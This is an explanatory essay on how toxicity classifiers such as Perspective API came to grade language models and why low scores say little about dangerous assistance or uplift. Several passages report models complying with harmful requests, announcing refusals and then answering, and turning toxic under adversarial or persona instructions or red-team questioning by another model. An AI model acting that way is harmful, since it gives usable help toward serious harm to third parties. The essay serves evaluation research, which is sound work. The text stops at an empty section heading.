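# Why low toxicity scores coexist with dangerous assistance from language models

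## What a toxicity score measures and what dangerous assistance is

A toxicity score is a number between 0 and 1, computed by software, that estimates how likely readers are to find a piece of text rude or offensive. Website operators use the scores to sort comments, and AI researchers use them to grade the text that language models write. A text with a low score is probably civil, but it can still be harmful. For example, a polite and accurate answer to a criminal's question can score close to zero. Researchers have nonetheless treated low toxicity scores as evidence that language models were safe.

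The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models to answer most requests and refuse others, according to a policy that sets out which to refuse.

A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that estimates which category an item like an email or a comment belongs to. It usually learns to do this from examples that people have labelled, and it does not write any text itself.

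### Perspective API and its score

Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is the toxicity classifier that matters most here. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw trained it on online comments and launched it in 2017. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

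Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition concerns how wording affects a conversation. Perspective also offers separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Threat is the closest of these to physical danger, but instructions for causing harm need not threaten anyone.

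A program gets a score by sending Perspective a text and the name of an attribute, as Google's *Get started with Perspective API* shows. The score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having that attribute, according to Perspective's documentation as quoted by a user of a similar classifier from the company Unitary. Readers disagree about which comments are toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

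A toxicity score does not measure severity, so a comment at 0.9 is not twice as rude as one at 0.45. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that readers of a real forum would find eight in ten such comments toxic. Suppose that 0.8 is right for the half-toxic data set, so that the odds are 4 to 1 that a comment with that score is toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic (an illustrative figure), the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, and the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

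To act on a score, a user has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set its default at 0.8. A commenter whose draft exceeds the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and Coral sends the comment to a moderator if the second draft still exceeds it. A reply on Unitary's code page suggests starting at 0.7 and adds that the right value depends on how a user weighs false alarms against misses. A comment at 0.75 would pass on a default Coral site but count as toxic in a study with a threshold of 0.7. When a paper reports that 2% of a model's answers were toxic, that percentage depends on the threshold as well as the model, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers often didn't report the threshold.

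### Dangerous assistance, harmful compliance and uplift

Dangerous assistance is model output that supplies usable help towards serious harm, whatever its tone. The help must be usable, so a working piece of malware (software that damages computers or breaks into them) qualifies but an essay on the history of malware does not. The labelling rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) draw a similar distinction. They count an answer as compliance if it opens with a disclaimer and then delivers the actionable content, and as refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but omits the actionable specifics.

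The victim of dangerous assistance is usually someone outside the conversation. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) sorts harms by who suffers them: the people a text is about, its reader, its apparent author, or society at large. Its example of harm to society is the use of a language model in weapons research. The paper observes that Perspective's definition of toxicity concerns the reader, who may leave the discussion. But a reader who receives the dangerous assistance they asked for has no reason to leave.

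Harmful compliance occurs when a model fulfils a request it should refuse under its policy. A developer who rewrites the policy can therefore change the count of harmful compliance even if the model's answers stay the same. Harmful compliance only partly overlaps with dangerous assistance. A model that answers a forbidden request with confident nonsense has complied but hasn't helped anyone. Correcting the grammar of a fake invoice is usable help, even though no sensible policy forbids correcting the grammar of invoices.

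A model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judged compliance by what each answer delivered. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 results with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's answer against a written rule. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. They withheld what the user wanted in 95% of cases about violent crime, but in only 47% of those in a category called specialised advice. A single compliance rate pools these categories and depends heavily on the mix of requests, so it is at best a rough guide to how much dangerous assistance a model gives.

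Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with a model, compared with the other tools available:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, task, model and other tools}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, task, other tools alone})$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the other tools are those the person could have used anyway, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. A correct answer to a dangerous question is dangerous assistance even if a library book contains the same material, but its uplift for someone who has the book may be close to zero.

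Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make the same comparison but use a ratio instead of the difference in the formula above. This choice changes which results look alarming. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If it raises the chance from 40% to 70%, the ratio is only 1.75, but the difference is 30 points, or 300 more successes for every 1,000 people who try. The ratio is useful for comparing tasks whose results come in different units. But if a person had no chance of succeeding unaided, the ratio is infinite whether the model raises the chance to 0.1% or to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, which is reasonable as a warning but doesn't measure how much the model helps.

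*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift": the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word with bad actors in mind, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The guidelines also distinguish uplift, which implies improvement, from a treatment effect, which can be negative. Strictly, then, the formula gives a treatment effect, which is uplift only when it is positive. The effect can be negative because a model can mislead the person it is helping.

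### A bread recipe

A response's toxicity score can change without changing how useful the response is. Suppose a model answers a request for a white loaf with a correct recipe that ends with 35 minutes in the oven at 220 °C. A toxicity classifier might give it 0.02. (All scores and probabilities in this example are illustrative.) If every step also includes an insult, such as calling the reader a useless idiot, the score rises to 0.9, but the recipe still produces the same loaf.

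Changing the oven temperature in the polite version to 120 °C leaves the score at 0.02, because the temperature doesn't affect how rude the text is. But a loaf baked at that temperature for 35 minutes is pale on the outside and raw in the middle.

How much a recipe helps also depends on the baker. A beginner with no cookbook might have a 20% chance of baking a decent loaf alone and an 80% chance with the model's correct recipe, a gain of 60 percentage points. If the beginner already has a good cookbook, the chance without the model rises to 75% and the gain shrinks to 5 points. A professional gains nothing. The text and its toxicity score are the same in all three cases. With the 120 °C version, the chance for the beginner without a cookbook might fall to 5%, lower than without the model, while the professional would spot the mistake at once.

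Even a toxicity classifier that never made a mistake about rudeness could not measure uplift. Its score depends only on the text, while uplift also depends on the reader, the task, the alternatives and whether the content is correct. If the same text can give a gain of 60 points in one case and zero in another, no score based on the text alone can equal uplift. Dangerous assistance is easier to assess, since someone who knows the subject can often check whether an answer is specific and correct, though they usually need to see the request too. Perspective's score estimates neither correctness nor specificity.

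Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, perhaps 80 words, so insults near the end of a long recipe would not have counted. Missing context can also distort the estimate of rudeness. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who says of some faulty experiments that they should all be killed, which sounds like a call to kill people if the sentence about the experiments is missing.

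### Four combinations of tone and use

Tone and usefulness for harm can occur in any combination.

| | Useful for serious harm | Not useful for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive** | An answer that abuses the user and then supplies working malware | A refusal that calls the user a worthless idiot and supplies nothing |
| **Civil** | A polite email that poses as a supplier and asks a clerk to pay an invoice into a new account | The correct bread recipe |

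A filter that relies on the toxicity score would tend to block the insulting refusal and pass the payment-fraud email. The email has to be polite, too. A clerk who gets abuse from a supplier may well pick up the phone, so adding insults to this text would make it less useful to the criminal as well as more toxic. (The bread recipe was different: there the insults made no difference to the result.)

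The insulting refusal is an extreme case, but milder forms are common. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the refusals in their sample gave ethical reasons, and many told the user that the request was wrong. Even when the prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals contained this kind of condemnation. These results show that a model can withhold help without being pleasant about it. It is unknown how many of the refusals would score as toxic, since the study did not run them through a toxicity classifier, and moral disapproval is much milder than calling someone an idiot.

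### Constructs, proxies and correlation

In measurement research, a construct is the defined property that a measurement is meant to capture. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts height, which a tape measure gives directly, with constructs such as mathematical reasoning, which have to be inferred from indicators like test scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers usually start from a broad and contested concept, narrow it to an explicit construct, and then build an instrument to measure the construct. For Perspective, the construct is toxicity as Jigsaw defines it, and the instrument is the classifier.

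A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the property they care about. Anyone who reads a toxicity score as a measure of danger is using it as a proxy.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its intended construct. It depends on the interpretation, so a toxicity score of 0.02 can be good evidence that an answer is civil but poor evidence that it is safe. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several things to check, including content, convergent and discriminant validity. A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. It has convergent validity if its results correlate with those of tests of similar things, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with those of tests of unrelated things. The toxicity score lacks content validity as a measure of danger because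 the definition of toxicity doesn't mention usable help.

Two terms from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describe examples in the table above. The payment-fraud email is a case of construct underrepresentation, because the score leaves out the kind of danger it poses. The insulting refusal shows construct-irrelevant variance, because its score rises for a reason unrelated to danger. People can substitute toxicity for danger without noticing. Rauh and colleagues warn that what a benchmark measures can unintentionally shift away from the harm its designers defined. Hartmann and colleagues found papers that use toxicity scores to answer questions about language-model safety without mentioning that toxicity and safety are different constructs.

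Separate constructs can still correlate, as height and weight do. The correlation between toxicity and harm depends heavily on which requests are sampled. Consider two invented samples of 100 answers each. The first contains answers to requests for harassing messages, where the abusive language is itself the means of harm. In it, 40 answers are both toxic and harmful, 40 are neither, 10 are only toxic and 10 are only harmful, so the correlation is 0.6. The second contains answers to technical and financial requests, nearly all of them civil. In it, 2 answers are toxic and harmful, 2 are toxic and harmless, 48 are civil and harmful, and 48 are civil and harmless, so the correlation is zero. A researcher who had only the harassment sample would conclude that toxicity scores track harm fairly well, which is true of that sample but not of the second.

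*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result for another trait of manner, sycophancy, which here means excessive flattery and validation of the user. The researchers trained three models on sycophantic answers, using both an ordinary method and a modified one designed to leave less of the trait behind. In the largest model, the modified method left 62.0% less sycophancy than the ordinary one, but refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusals fell. The researchers then repeated the harmful requests with an added line urging the models to comply. Under that pressure, the ordinary training had weakened refusal substantially, and a selected version of the modified training recovered about 95% of the loss in the largest model. This is only an analogy for toxicity, but the underlying requests were the same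 in both tests, and one added line of pressure changed how closely refusal tracked sycophancy.

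## 2017 to 2020: a score for online comments becomes a test for language models

Jigsaw built Perspective to protect people from each other. Lucy Vasserman, who worked on the service, told Tech Brew (2023) that when it launched in 2017, the team was thinking about people talking to other people. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting with women who had faced Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in video gaming. The harassers had tried to silence these women, which helps explain why Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions leaving a discussion. By 2020, researchers were using Perspective's toxicity score to test language models.

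### From comments to a score

Perspective's method came from a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia by researchers at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) began with 63 million comments from the pages where editors discuss articles and each other. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were personal attacks, which gave a program few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks, posted around the time of the block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

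At least ten crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues got better results when they labeled each comment with the fraction of workers who considered it an attack than when they used the majority vote. For example, a comment that 7 of 10 workers considered an attack got a label of 0.7 rather than 1.

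The classifier used only the text of the comment. It broke the text into short runs of characters, and training gave each run a weight according to how strongly it went with attacks. (Runs of characters cope better than whole words with the inventive spelling of people who swear online.) In the simplest version, called logistic regression, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

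where $x_i$ counts how often run $i$ occurs, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ sets the score for a text with no informative runs. Suppose that $b$ is −4, which gives a score of 0.02. An insult whose runs add 5 to the sum raises the score to 0.73. A courteous sentence adds almost nothing, so its score stays near 0.02. (These weights are invented.)

Training looks for the weights that make the scores fit the labels best. For a comment with label $y$, the quantity to minimise is

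$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = y$. A label of 0.7 therefore pulls the score towards 0.7, and the classifier ends up estimating what share of workers would call a text an attack. The best version did this about as well as the pooled judgement of three workers.

For Perspective, Jigsaw asked raters about toxicity instead of personal attacks. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation it came from. The options were "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. When crowd workers applied the same guidelines to 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues had assembled for testing, 8% were rated toxic. The classifier grew more complex, and by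 2021 it was a neural network that represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. Hartmann and colleagues put the training data for a later version at 38 million records.

It is less clear where all the comments came from. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) lists Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites as the sources for the toxicity model. Rieder and Skop agree about Wikipedia, but report that the newspaper's archive of 16 million moderated comments was used to train a separate set of models, which score qualities such as incoherence and spam. Both accounts can be true if crowd workers also rated some of the newspaper's comments. Outsiders can't check, because the training set is proprietary.

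### A looser rule for the raters

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the rating scheme required only one of these conditions. Rieder and Skop quote the raters' instructions, which covered rude comments and also any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

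Under their instructions, raters could mark a comment as toxic if two old friends were rudely swearing at each other over a football result, even though neither is going to leave. They could also mark a courteous reply that lists forty mistakes in a newcomer's first article, because the newcomer may well give up. Neither example meets the public definition, so someone who uses that definition to interpret a score is relying on a narrower rule than the one raters were given.

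Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), most of them at Jigsaw, used the version with both conditions rather than the looser wording in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group from neither community rated 25,500 news comments. In each comparison with the control group, average ratings differed by at least one point on the four-point scale for about 12% of comments. For threats, a difference that large occurred in about 0.5% of comments.

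The link between rudeness and leaving a discussion is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxic posts apparently keep some readers there longer.

Neither version of the rule covers dangerous assistance. The separate threat score doesn't cover it either, because it concerns what a text expresses. Goyal and colleagues asked their raters to look for an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on someone.

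### Why polite harmful text scores low

The classifier learned which words went with toxic ratings and relied on them heavily, as its mistakes show most clearly. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users found harmless comments scored as toxic when they mentioned race, religion or gender, and traces the problem to skewed labels on the training comments that contained such words. Borkan and colleagues measured the effect with simple made-up sentences. In Perspective's first version, a harmless sentence with the word "gay" scored lower than a toxic sentence about another group only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Jigsaw then added harmless text containing such words to the training data, and by the sixth version the figure was 84%.

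A comment with swear words is also likely to count as toxic, whatever the author's tone or intent, according to the data card for Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data sets and models.

The same reliance on words lowers the scores of polite harmful text. A payment-fraud email contains a greeting, a request and a thank-you, all common in harmless comments. Malware consists mostly of commands, variable names and punctuation. A calm technical explanation uses vocabulary that rarely appears in arguments. None of these texts has to contain the insults, slurs and threats that raise a score. The raters had no category for civil text that was useful to a criminal, so the classifier had no labels from which to learn that such text is dangerous.

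These texts also look quite unlike the comments in the training data. A classifier can behave erratically on unfamiliar material, so this difference alone doesn't guarantee a low score. For example, programmers routinely write about killing a process, and the word "killing" might push a score up. The expectation that code and business email score low is inferred from how the classifier works.

Television news provides an indirect test, since it is also calmer than a comment section. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had people rate the incivility of 219 passages, each about 200 words long, from three American programmes on a scale of 1 to 10. Only one of the passages that people found civil or borderline scored above 0.5 on Perspective. But many passages that people found uncivil also scored low, especially sarcastic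 ones. A sneering passage about the White House got 7.5 from the human raters and 0.12 from Perspective. Across all passages, the correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.51. Perspective thus missed much of the calmly worded hostility, even though it was built to measure something far closer to hostility than to usefulness to a criminal.

The lack of context was partly deliberate. Wulczyn and colleagues left out the surrounding discussion and the author's history so that editors and journalists could test the classifier by typing in examples, and so that it would work outside Wikipedia. Jigsaw later reported research in which context changed people's judgements of a significant share of comments, but adding it did not improve the classifiers. Leaving out context made it easy to score text from any source, including a language model, but it also means that a model's answer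 is scored without the user's request. For example, "Yes, that should work" gets the same score whether the user has described a bread recipe or a plan to defraud a pensioner.

Perspective did not check facts either, and it scored only the first 501 characters of long answers. In a computer program, those characters may contain little more than a copyright notice and a list of libraries. Even within the scored text, a single insult could affect the score less when more text surrounded it.

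### The prompts and the two metrics

Most language models in 2020 continued whatever text a user typed instead of answering questions as chatbots do. Sometimes the continuation was abusive. Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built RealToxicityPrompts to measure how often this happened.

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to score sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale because a random sample would have contained little toxic text. It then cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. The abuse was usually confined to one half, so many toxic sentences produced harmless prompts. The final set has 99,016 prompts, averaging about 12 tokens (words or parts of words). Of the prompts, 21,744 are toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and 77,272 are not.

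Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored them. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the two metrics are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } \max_{j} s_{ij} \geq 0.5}{N}$$

Expected maximum toxicity shows how bad the worst continuation typically is, and toxicity probability shows how often at least one continuation crosses the threshold. Here is an invented example with three prompts and only four continuations for each:

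| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20, 0.91, 0.15, 0.33 | 0.91 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.11 + 0.91) / 3, or about 0.55. The toxicity probability is 2/3, because prompts A and C each have a continuation above 0.5. Only 2 of the 12 continuations are toxic, and the average score of all 12 is 0.22. Both metrics depend only on the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt, so they are much higher than the rate at which a model produces toxic text.

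### What the models produced

Gehman and colleagues tested five models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, of which GPT-3 was by far the largest. CTRL could write in different styles on command, and they counted it as two models because they tested it in both a web style and a Wikipedia style.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
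|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Toxic prompts led to more toxic text, as expected. More worryingly, about half of the harmless prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For GPT-3 the figure was 0.50, which implies a toxic rate of only 2.7% per continuation if every prompt carried the same risk, since $1 - 0.973^{25}$ is about 0.5. If some prompts were riskier than others, the overall rate must have been higher. GPT-3 was no better than GPT-2, despite being more than a thousand times larger.

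Gehman and colleagues found that the models produced toxic text even without a prompt, with each model's expected maximum toxicity passing 0.5 within 100 samples. They suspected the training data, and found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set were toxic according to Perspective. At least 40,000 documents in that set had also appeared on a Reddit forum that Reddit later quarantined.

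"RealToxicityPrompts" also tested ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, which shows how much toxic text contains no word from such a list. Further training on non-toxic web documents reduced the probability to 0.23. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, reduced it to 0.17.

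Some of PPLM's apparent advantage may come from its smaller sample. Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt because the method was so slow, and fewer attempts mean fewer chances of a toxic continuation. With 10 attempts, unmodified GPT-2 would also have scored lower, somewhere between 0.23 and 0.48 depending on how unevenly the risk was spread over the prompts.

### Checking the classifier against human judgement

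Gehman and colleagues knew that Perspective was imperfect, so three of them judged the toxicity of 100 human-written web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with Perspective's scores on the web documents, but 0.65 on the GPT-2 texts. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the judgements and the scores have in common, which drops from 69% to 42%. With 100 texts in each group, chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of this size.

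A correlation of 0.65 is still respectable, given how much people disagree about toxicity. The classifier can detect a large difference between two models, but a small difference could come from its errors on machine-written text.

Gehman and colleagues treated the score as a probability of toxicity, which made 0.5 a natural threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also dispute this interpretation, arguing that because of how Jigsaw normalised the scores, it holds at best for data in which half the texts are toxic. The threshold was therefore more of a convention than it looked, and Jigsaw's later retraining of the classifier moved many of the benchmark's own prompts across it.

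### Why Perspective was a reasonable choice

Abuse was the harm visible to anyone who used these models. A company that used GPT-2 for autocomplete in 2020 had good reason to fear that it would insult customers, and RealToxicityPrompts tested for that kind of output.

People had much less reason to fear that these models would give competent help with a crime. Gehman and colleagues mention that such models produced incoherent, bland and repetitive text, which would be a serious problem in technical instructions. The studies they cite looked at models older than GPT-3, so there is little evidence about GPT-3 itself, the strongest model of the day. Their benchmark could hardly have detected dangerous assistance with any classifier, because its outputs were only 20 tokens long, or about 15 words, and few useful instructions are that short.

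Perspective also suited the scale of the test. With 25 continuations for each of 99,016 prompts, a full test of one model produces about 2.5 million texts. One person spending ten seconds on each would need more than three years of full-time work, and Jigsaw's method called for ten raters per comment. Perspective took about a tenth of a second per text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so it could score them all in three days, even one at a time. It was free, and Jigsaw raised the usage limit on request. Researchers could submit raw text and get back a single number.

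Jigsaw's classifier also had a good reputation. Jigsaw belonged to Google, had worked with Wikimedia and the *New York Times*, and published more about its classifier than most companies did. *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, a Jigsaw paper, reports that the service handled almost two billion requests a day from over 1,000 partners. Hartmann and colleagues report that the classifier did better than academic hate speech classifiers in real-world tests, although it did poorly in absolute terms.

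Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because machine learning models will always make mistakes. A benchmark with millions of texts leaves little room for human review. Hede and colleagues pointed out that researchers had validated the scores only for moderating online comments. Gehman and colleagues themselves described the classifier's bias against minorities and called for better policies on releasing large models, given the potential for misuse. They argued that toxic language hinders safe deployment, which makes low toxicity one requirement for a safe model, but not necessarily the only one.

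Perspective probably stayed in use mainly because it made results comparable. A research group with a new method for reducing toxicity could use the same prompts and classifier as earlier work and compare its two scores with GPT-2's. If the group chose a better classifier, it would first have to rescore everyone else's models. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, and they attribute its wide use largely to this comparability rather than to its accuracy.

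## 2021 to 2023: falling toxicity scores are reported as safety gains

From 2021, the companies with the largest language models published the models' toxicity results alongside results for skills such as reading comprehension. The early results mostly showed a toxicity problem. By 2023, the newest chatbots produced almost no toxic text in these tests, and their developers listed this as one of the ways the models had become safer.

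People can draw three conclusions from a lower toxicity score. The narrowest is that the model is less toxic on the tested prompts, which the score supports directly, apart from the classifier's mistakes. A broader conclusion is that the model is less harmful in general, which also requires evidence about other harms, including dangerous assistance, and about requests unlike those in the test. The broadest is that the model is safer to deploy, which depends on who will use it, how closely the developer monitors them, and how much a criminal could gain from the model's capabilities.

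Suppose an old model writes toxic text in response to 60 of 1,000 test prompts, and its successor does so for 10. The successor is less toxic on these prompts, but if it can also write working malware, which the old model could not, it may still be more dangerous to release.

### Early results came with warnings

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested six DeepMind models, ranging from one with 44 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to Gopher, with 280 billion. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt in a 10% sample of RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored them. After toxic prompts, larger models wrote more toxic text, although the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. When the models wrote without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. The larger models were apparently better at matching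 the tone of the preceding text.

Meta also published an unflattering result about its own model. *OPT* (2022) reported that OPT-175B wrote toxic text more often than OpenAI's Davinci, a version of GPT-3, or Google's PaLM. Its developers suspected that unmoderated social media text in the training data was the cause. Neither paper presented its toxicity results as evidence that a model was safe.

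Rae and colleagues pointed out that toxicity classifiers "quantify one type of harm", and that a lower score isn't always an improvement. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a program translating an abusive message has to keep the abuse to be accurate. They did not assume a particular application in their tests, so they could not say what level of toxicity was right.

Three researchers on the Gopher paper, Johannes Welbl, Laura Weidinger and Maribeth Rauh, also led papers with more detailed warnings. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways to make a model less toxic and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. After strong detoxification, people often disagreed with Perspective's remaining high scores.

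An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 200 toxic texts out of 1,000 and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, so that 9% of its flags are mistakes. Detoxification then cuts the toxic texts to 5, but the classifier still flags 20 harmless ones, so 80% of its flags are now mistakes. Any further fall in the measured toxicity rate will come mostly from removing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, such as text that mentions a minority group. Welbl and colleagues found that the detoxified models did become worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

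*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts the risks of language models into six areas. It groups toxic language with discrimination and exclusion, and puts malicious uses, such as fraud and help with cyberattacks, in a separate area. By this classification, a toxicity test covers only part of the first area and doesn't measure malicious uses at all.

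Rauh and colleagues used Perspective as a case study in their 2022 paper on harmful text because researchers had taken a tool for scoring online comments and applied it to model output. Perspective scores how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. When a model completes half a sentence for a benchmark, there is no discussion to leave, so it is unclear what the score means.

OpenAI's researchers cited the papers that gave these warnings, Welbl's and Weidinger's, in the 2022 work that first presented lower toxicity as a benefit of training a model on human feedback.

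### Politeness on request

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that carries out instructions instead of continuing text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that the reward model gave its answers higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

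The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, the reward model puts the chance of that preference at $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. The rewards therefore reflect whatever the contractors liked. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness. A courteous and competent answer could thus earn a high reward even if the request was harmful, which would make the model politer and more willing to help with harm at the same time.

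Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, both with Perspective and with human ratings of the answers to 1,729 prompts. When they told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When they told the models to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

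All three results make sense if the training mainly taught the model to follow instructions. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following an instruction to be respectful, and also at following the opposite instruction. Its low toxicity score under the respectful instruction is real, but it depends on the instruction as well as the model.

The least toxic version in the study had been trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. Human raters liked its text least, and it continued the prompts least well. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken answers, which would have been less likely to offend anyone.

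Instructions had already produced a similar effect in Gopher. Rae and colleagues turned it into a chatbot by placing a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant before each conversation. With this description, larger models were no longer more toxic than smaller ones. But in a separate study, another copy of Gopher generated questions that led the chatbot to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes.

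Tests of OpenAI's later models had similar results. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found low toxicity in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts under ordinary conditions, but adversarial instructions could make both models produce toxic text. GPT-4 was more vulnerable, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) found that telling ChatGPT to speak as a well-known person raised its toxicity up to sixfold, depending on the person.

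Ordinary questions rarely produced toxic replies. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) scored ChatGPT's replies to 3,025 prompts on academic subjects, and none scored above 0.38. The average was 0.031 for the humanities and 0.018 for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The technical replies looked slightly safer, although someone building a weapon needs technical knowledge. Requests for insults consistently produced toxic replies. So did some innocent questions about language, such as a request for a word to replace "stupid", because a helpful answer has to list similar words.

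Refusals also lower the toxicity rate. *DecodingTrust* noted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes apologised and declined to continue a toxic prompt. Such a reply would probably count as non-toxic, just like a civil continuation. The rate can therefore fall because a model writes more gently, refuses more often, or both. More frequent refusals might also reduce dangerous assistance, but the toxicity rate doesn't show how much of the fall comes from them.

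### Toxicity rates under a safety heading

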